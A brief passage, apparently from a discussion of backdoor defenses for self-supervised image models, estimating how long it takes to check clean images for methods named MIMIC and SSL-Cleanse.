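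Checking the clean images can take longer than the repair. At two seconds per image, it would take a little over an hour to check MIMIC's 2,000 images and about seven hours to check the 12,700 that SSL-Cleanse used on ImageNet-100.
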